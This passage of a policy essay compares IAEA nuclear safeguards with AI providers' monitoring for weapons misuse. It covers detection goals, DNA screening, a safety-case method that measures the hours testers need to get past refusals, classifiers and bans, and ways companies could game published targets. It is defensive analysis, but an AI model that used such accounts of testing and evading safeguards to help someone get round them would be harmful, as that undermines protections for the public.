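An attacker may also use more than one monitored service. Each provider then sees only part of the activity and may miss a pattern that would be obvious in a complete record. Governments report their exports and imports of nuclear material to the IAEA, which can compare the two reports of each shipment, but AI providers have no such central body.

A provider can connect several accounts on its own service by checking identities or comparing payment details. Connecting accounts across different providers requires the providers to share information. Exchanging whole conversations would expose innocent people's private questions to companies they never chose to use. A notice that a provider has banned somebody for suspected weapons work would reveal much less.

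Such notices can also spread mistakes. If every provider automatically copied the others' bans, a virologist wrongly banned by one would lose access to all of them. The IAEA's experience with intelligence suggests a better rule. Inspectors used Israel's claim about Turquzabad to decide where to look, then got the evidence from their own samples. A provider that receives a notice could likewise review the person's account more closely but act only on what it finds there.

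Information sharing also depends on trust. Iran complained in November 2026 that a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme could compromise the confidentiality of inspections, and the IAEA had to promise to protect what it learned. AI users may be less willing to accept monitoring if they think their questions will reach competitors or foreign governments. Providers should therefore limit the notices to grave cases, record who receives them, and let users appeal.

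Sharing would not help with open-weight models that people run privately. It would also cover only the providers that take part, so an attacker could choose one that does not.

### Checks on physical steps

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium partly because the last stages of building a weapon are hard to detect. Allison and Herzog note that this work can be done in small laboratories. Every route to a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, so monitoring their production is useful however the state acquired its knowledge.

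DNA synthesis is the nearest equivalent in biology. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The check works the same way whether the customer used a monitored AI model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It therefore helps against several routes at once, as a better chance of finding the hidden plant does in the earlier example.

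Screening works only if most companies take part. Suppose that companies with three quarters of the market screen their orders and detect 80% of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a company at random, in proportion to its sales, has a 60% chance of being detected, but one who knows which companies don't screen can order from them with no chance of detection. If those companies also screened, that would do more against an informed attacker than raising the detection rate from 80% to 95%.

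Some dangerous biological projects do not need ordered DNA. Chemical weapons depend on different materials, which governments control separately. A cyberattack may need no special material, so there may be no physical step to check. The defence against a cyberattacker with an unmonitored model is mostly to repair vulnerable systems before the attack.

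## Who sets the goals and checks that they are met

Nuclear inspectors, DNA companies and AI providers all have to decide how much detection is enough, and they cannot determine this by measurement alone. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and also depend on policy. So it matters who sets the goals and whether outsiders can find out if inspectors meet them.

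Governments have argued over such numbers before. In early 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but their data gave no basis for choosing either number. Each government had judged how much uncertainty it would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

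### From detection goal to annual report

The IAEA's detection goals, which date from 1977, are guidelines that staff use to derive an inspection goal for each plant. Each inspection goal has two components. The quantity component covers the work needed to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity (SQ) over the accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness component covers the checks during the year that should reveal an abrupt diversion.

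To decide what work was needed, staff considered every plausible way of removing an SQ from each type of plant, including how an operator might hide the loss in the accounts. These studies led to a checklist called the Safeguards Criteria, according to Bytchkov and Carlson in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. It required, for example, at least one complete inventory a year and a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of direct-use material. James Larrimore, technical secretary of the project that wrote the definitive version, says in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the work took three years and was meant to make inspections consistent around the world. The IAEA adopted the result in 1991.

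Each year, staff compare the inspectors' work with these requirements and report to the Board of Governors in the Safeguards Implementation Report. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) explains the grades. Inspectors fully attain the quantity component if they meet all the criteria for every category of material at the plant. They partially attain it if they meet only those that cover the most likely ways of diverting material. To partially attain the timeliness component, they must make the required checks in more than 70% of the periods and exceed no deadline by more than 30%.

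Missing a goal is not evidence of diversion. Staff look for the reason and ask the state to correct it if necessary. Nor does attaining a goal prove that nothing is missing, though the staff came close to claiming this in the first annual report. In that report, which covered 41 states in 1976, they said they were confident that there had been "no diversion at all", a conclusion that no plan based on random samples could support. They were more careful in the report for 1980. Inspectors had found no anomaly that would indicate a diversion, so the staff considered it reasonable to conclude that the material was still in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

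### How often inspectors met the goals

FDD's extracts from the annual reports show how much work inspectors completed. The table gives the number of facilities where they fully attained each component in 2000, and the number where they met their objectives in 2010:

| Type of facility | Quantity, 2000 | Timeliness, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 155 of 182 | 178 of 194 |
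| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 41 of 52 |
| Other | 109 of 119 | 105 of 119 | 218 of 235 |

In 1983 the agency named full attainment at every facility as its eventual target, but in 2000 inspectors fully attained each component at about 88% of facilities. The quantity results were weakest at reprocessing and enrichment plants, which can produce weapons-usable material, although there were only 13 of these. Inspectors fully attained the quantity component at 93% of the 58 facilities with plutonium or high-enriched uranium that was not in irradiated fuel.

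The 2010 figures combine quantity and timeliness, so they do not show whether performance improved. The report for 2015 gave no attainment figures.

The figures were useful partly because staff also analysed the failures. Bytchkov and Carlson list the main causes from 1982 to 1991:

- Inspectors had no adequate way to verify used fuel in storage ponds. A night-vision device that picks up the fuel's faint glow in water came into effective use between 1984 and 1986.
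- They lacked equipment to measure finished fuel assemblies at the factories. A new neutron detector solved this at a number of plants.
- They had no good method for material still being processed in large plants. The agency, governments and operators had practically solved this by 1989.
- Cameras and seals were not reliable enough where material was too difficult to reach for a second measurement. Inspectors began using two systems that would not fail for the same reason.

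The report for 2000 still discussed each failure but did not name the facility or country. The later reports that FDD examined did not give this much detail.

An attainment rate can also look good because the goal is easy, so readers need to see the goal as well as the rate. At the few plants where the IAEA had set its goal as high as five SQs, inspectors could fully attain it and still have a poor chance of detecting the loss of one SQ.

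The IAEA marked *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) "For official use only" and asked the Board to release only the agency's conclusions and a background summary. Member governments receive the whole report, so they can question the staff about it, but the public generally has to rely on the conclusions.

### A separate plan for each state

The uniform checklist had critics from the start. Larrimore writes that states with large nuclear programmes felt they were inspected too much. Iraq's secret programme then showed that inspectors could check declared plants properly and still miss the main danger. In 2004 the IAEA introduced the state-level concept, which led to a separate plan for each country.

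At light-water reactors, for example, the uniform criteria required inspectors to close the accounts every 12 months, but operators normally refuel less often, and refuelling is the most efficient time to check the fuel. Under a state-level plan, the IAEA can wait for refuelling if it is satisfied with its checks on the other steps a state would need to make a nuclear weapon, such as separating plutonium from the used fuel.

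By the end of 2018 the agency had written such plans for 130 of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in that group. In 67 states and Taiwan, the agency had also reduced routine inspections because it had found no sign of undeclared work. These places had 78% of all the facilities under safeguards but took up 65% of the inspectors' days in the field, or about 16 days per facility, compared with 29 elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because the other group included Iran, where inspectors were also monitoring a separate nuclear deal, but it suggests that the agency spent more time per facility where it had less assurance.

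Several governments objected in 2012 that the Board had never properly reviewed or approved the new concept. Some also feared that the plans would discriminate between countries and let political judgements replace technical ones. The concern about discrimination is serious, since the IAEA's statute forbids it. The agency answered that every plan pursues the same objectives and only the work needed to meet them differs. Larrimore quotes the guiding phrase "differentiation without discrimination". After two explanatory reports and a year of consultation, the member states welcomed the clarifications in 2014.

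That principle is sound, but outsiders find it hard to check whether the agency follows it. Under the uniform criteria, a government could compare the inspections it received with a common standard. Bytchkov and Carlson note that very little information is now available on how staff turn a state-level plan into a year's inspections.

A separate inspection plan for each country is probably a better use of a small budget than identical inspections everywhere. The IAEA could still report how many of its targets it met in each group of states, and why it missed the others, without revealing any country's plan. It did something similar in 2000.

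### Targets at AI companies

AI companies, by contrast, publish measured detection rates but don't say what rate would be too low. No leading developer appears to have committed to a minimum probability of detecting harmful users, or to a deadline in days for reviewing a flagged account. OpenAI promises quick reviews and immediate bans but gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", a phrase that doesn't specify how low the risk must be or who would have to tolerate it.

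Google DeepMind proposes to show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that a model cannot give dangerous help. Once a model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, which requires a way to estimate risk from test results.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends a general procedure in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has five steps:

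1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because users may develop new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

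This resembles the IAEA's chain from goal to report, except that it does not require numbers. The institute gives the example of a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. No test could confirm that safeguards meet this requirement if it is taken literally. Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's rules for safeguards agreements had the same weakness until the agency set figures for "timely" and "significant". A developer could do the same in the first step by stating how often the safeguards may fail.

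### How a safety case estimates risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on misuse safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer who has to show that a model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, called T. It considers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

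The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The results give a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time for each ban. A second team determines the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Suppose a tester needs 20 hours to get the answers and would have been banned five times. If each new account takes 10 hours to get, the total is 70 hours.

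The developer then has to find out whether that much extra work would stop anyone. For this, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model". It combines two estimates, which are how long people would be willing to work on an attack and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Time spent getting past safeguards is no longer available for the attack itself. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which 1,000 people a year attempt an attack:

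| Time they will spend | People | Chance of success without AI | With unguarded AI | With guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 900 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 90 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 24 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.19 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

The unguarded model adds 2.11 expected successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.57. The safeguards stop everyone who would give up after a month but do little to stop the ten most patient people, who account for more than half of the remaining increase.

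If T were 0.75, the developer could release the guarded model. But someone may find a new attack after release, so Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to keep testing and to correct any problem before the risk exceeds T. They assume a correction takes one month, and call that figure an arbitrary placeholder for whatever a developer can conservatively promise.

The added risk depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. If the safeguards in the example failed completely for one month of the year, the added risk would rise from 0.57 to 0.70, which is still below T. If the developer took two months to repair them, the risk would rise to 0.83. A developer that knows how much risk it can accept can therefore calculate how quickly it has to respond, much as the IAEA worked out inspection intervals from conversion times. The deadline would have to be shorter than the calculated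 one, because users keep the answers they received before the repair.

The method's main advantage is that it measures refusals, classifiers and bans in one unit, hours of an attacker's time. The IAEA never found a way to combine its material accounts, cameras and seals into a single measure. But hours are a poor measure of some deterrents, such as the fear of prison, which may stop somebody who has plenty of time.

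The estimate also depends on experts' judgements of how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, which no test of the safeguards can check. The safety case needs a separate argument that the model adds danger only by helping novices, and that claim is doubtful if people with some training gain the most. Clymer and colleagues leave the choice of T to others.

### Checks by outsiders

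AI companies now choose their own standards, test their own safeguards and decide what to publish. IAEA staff also wrote the criteria and graded the inspectors' work, but they had to report the results to a board of member governments.

Companies have begun to accept more outside checks. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having evaluators from other organisations work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. Both embedded evaluators and an auditor could examine misuse monitoring, but the evaluators could do so especially well because they could see how reviewers handle real cases. Without an agreed detection goal, however, either could confirm only that a company follows its own procedures,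 and the accord has no legal force to make it follow them.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and fine the provider. It can apply these powers to misuse safeguards because the serious risks covered by the Act include making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate, so the Commission would have to judge case by case what is adequate.

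Shared technical standards are still at an early stage. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published its view of which practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would help develop them.

### An example of an AI detection goal

A detection goal for AI could look like the one below. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has adopted them. The goal covers only biological weapons and applies when blocking has failed and a user has received dangerous answers.

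| Part of the goal | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | Within 90 days, one user receives answers that would get a person with one or two university biology courses past an essential step towards a biological weapon, and that public sources from a fixed date would not have provided |
| Deadline | A reviewer reaches a decision within three days of the last of these answers |
| Detection probability | At least 90%, shown with 95% confidence |
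| False alarms | The provider wrongly suspends no more than one innocent user in a million each month |
| Response | The provider suspends the account at once, preserves its records, and decides within another 24 hours whether to inform the police |

If the police needed another week to find the user, the whole response would take 11 days. That would be soon enough if the user still had months of laboratory work to do, but possibly too late if they had prepared everything else. As with the IAEA's goals, a provider could set a tighter target for a particular product, such as one that gives more help with laboratory work.

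A provider could test most of this now. It can measure the deadline and the response from its own records. It can test the detection probability with hidden testers, and catching all of 29 independent ones in time would meet the target. The provider would have to let these testers past its blocks to learn what happens when blocking fails.

Outside specialists could estimate the number of false alarms by re-examining a random sample of suspended accounts. With 1.2 billion users, the limit would be 1,200 wrongful suspensions a month. If the provider suspended 3,000 accounts in a month and the specialists judged 30 of 100 sampled accounts to be innocent, the estimate would be 900 wrongful suspensions, which is within the limit.

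The definition of the harmful event is harder to test because it depends on expert judgement. A provider could give the same 50 conversations to two separate panels and see how often the panels agree. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work before anybody relies on the detection rate.

A company should not choose these numbers alone, because it could save money by setting a loose goal while the public bore most of the risk. It seems reasonable to follow the IAEA's division of labour, with outside specialists proposing the figures and a public authority approving them and receiving the results.

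### How a company could game the target

Once a company has published a target, its staff have a reason to meet it in the easiest way. They could choose testers who use familiar methods, or find out which accounts belong to testers and review those more carefully. An independent body should therefore recruit the testers and keep reviewers from learning which accounts are theirs.

A company could also repeat the test until it passed. If its true detection rate were just under 90%, it would have about a 5% chance of catching all 29 testers in one round, but a 38% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. The company should have to announce each round beforehand and publish every result.

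There are other ways to game the deadline. Measuring from when software flags the account, instead of from the last harmful answer, would hide any delay before the flag. Reviewers short of time could dismiss difficult cases, and every dismissal would count as a decision within three days. The specialists who re-examine suspensions should therefore also check a sample of dismissals.

A provider might meet the limit on false alarms by replacing suspensions with refusals, which the goal does not count. Biologists would then be denied legitimate help while the published figure improved. The provider should report refusals of harmless requests as well as suspensions.

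The most tempting way for a company to meet a detection goal is to change the goal. It could narrow the definition of a harmful event, exclude business customers whose conversations it does not store, or use a later cutoff date for public sources so that fewer answers count as new. Some changes will be justified, as some of the IAEA's looser inspection goals were. The company should explain each change and report its results under both the old and new goals for at least a year.

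Critics can misuse a target as well. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible, and keep raising the standard. Daley is writing about a treaty between the United States and China on training AI models, but a company's opponents could treat a single missed attacker in the same way. Daley's remedies would help here too. The parties should agree on the type of attacker before the test, disclose who paid for it, and have someone else repeat it. They can keep the methods secret where necessary and still publish the conclusions with their margins of error.
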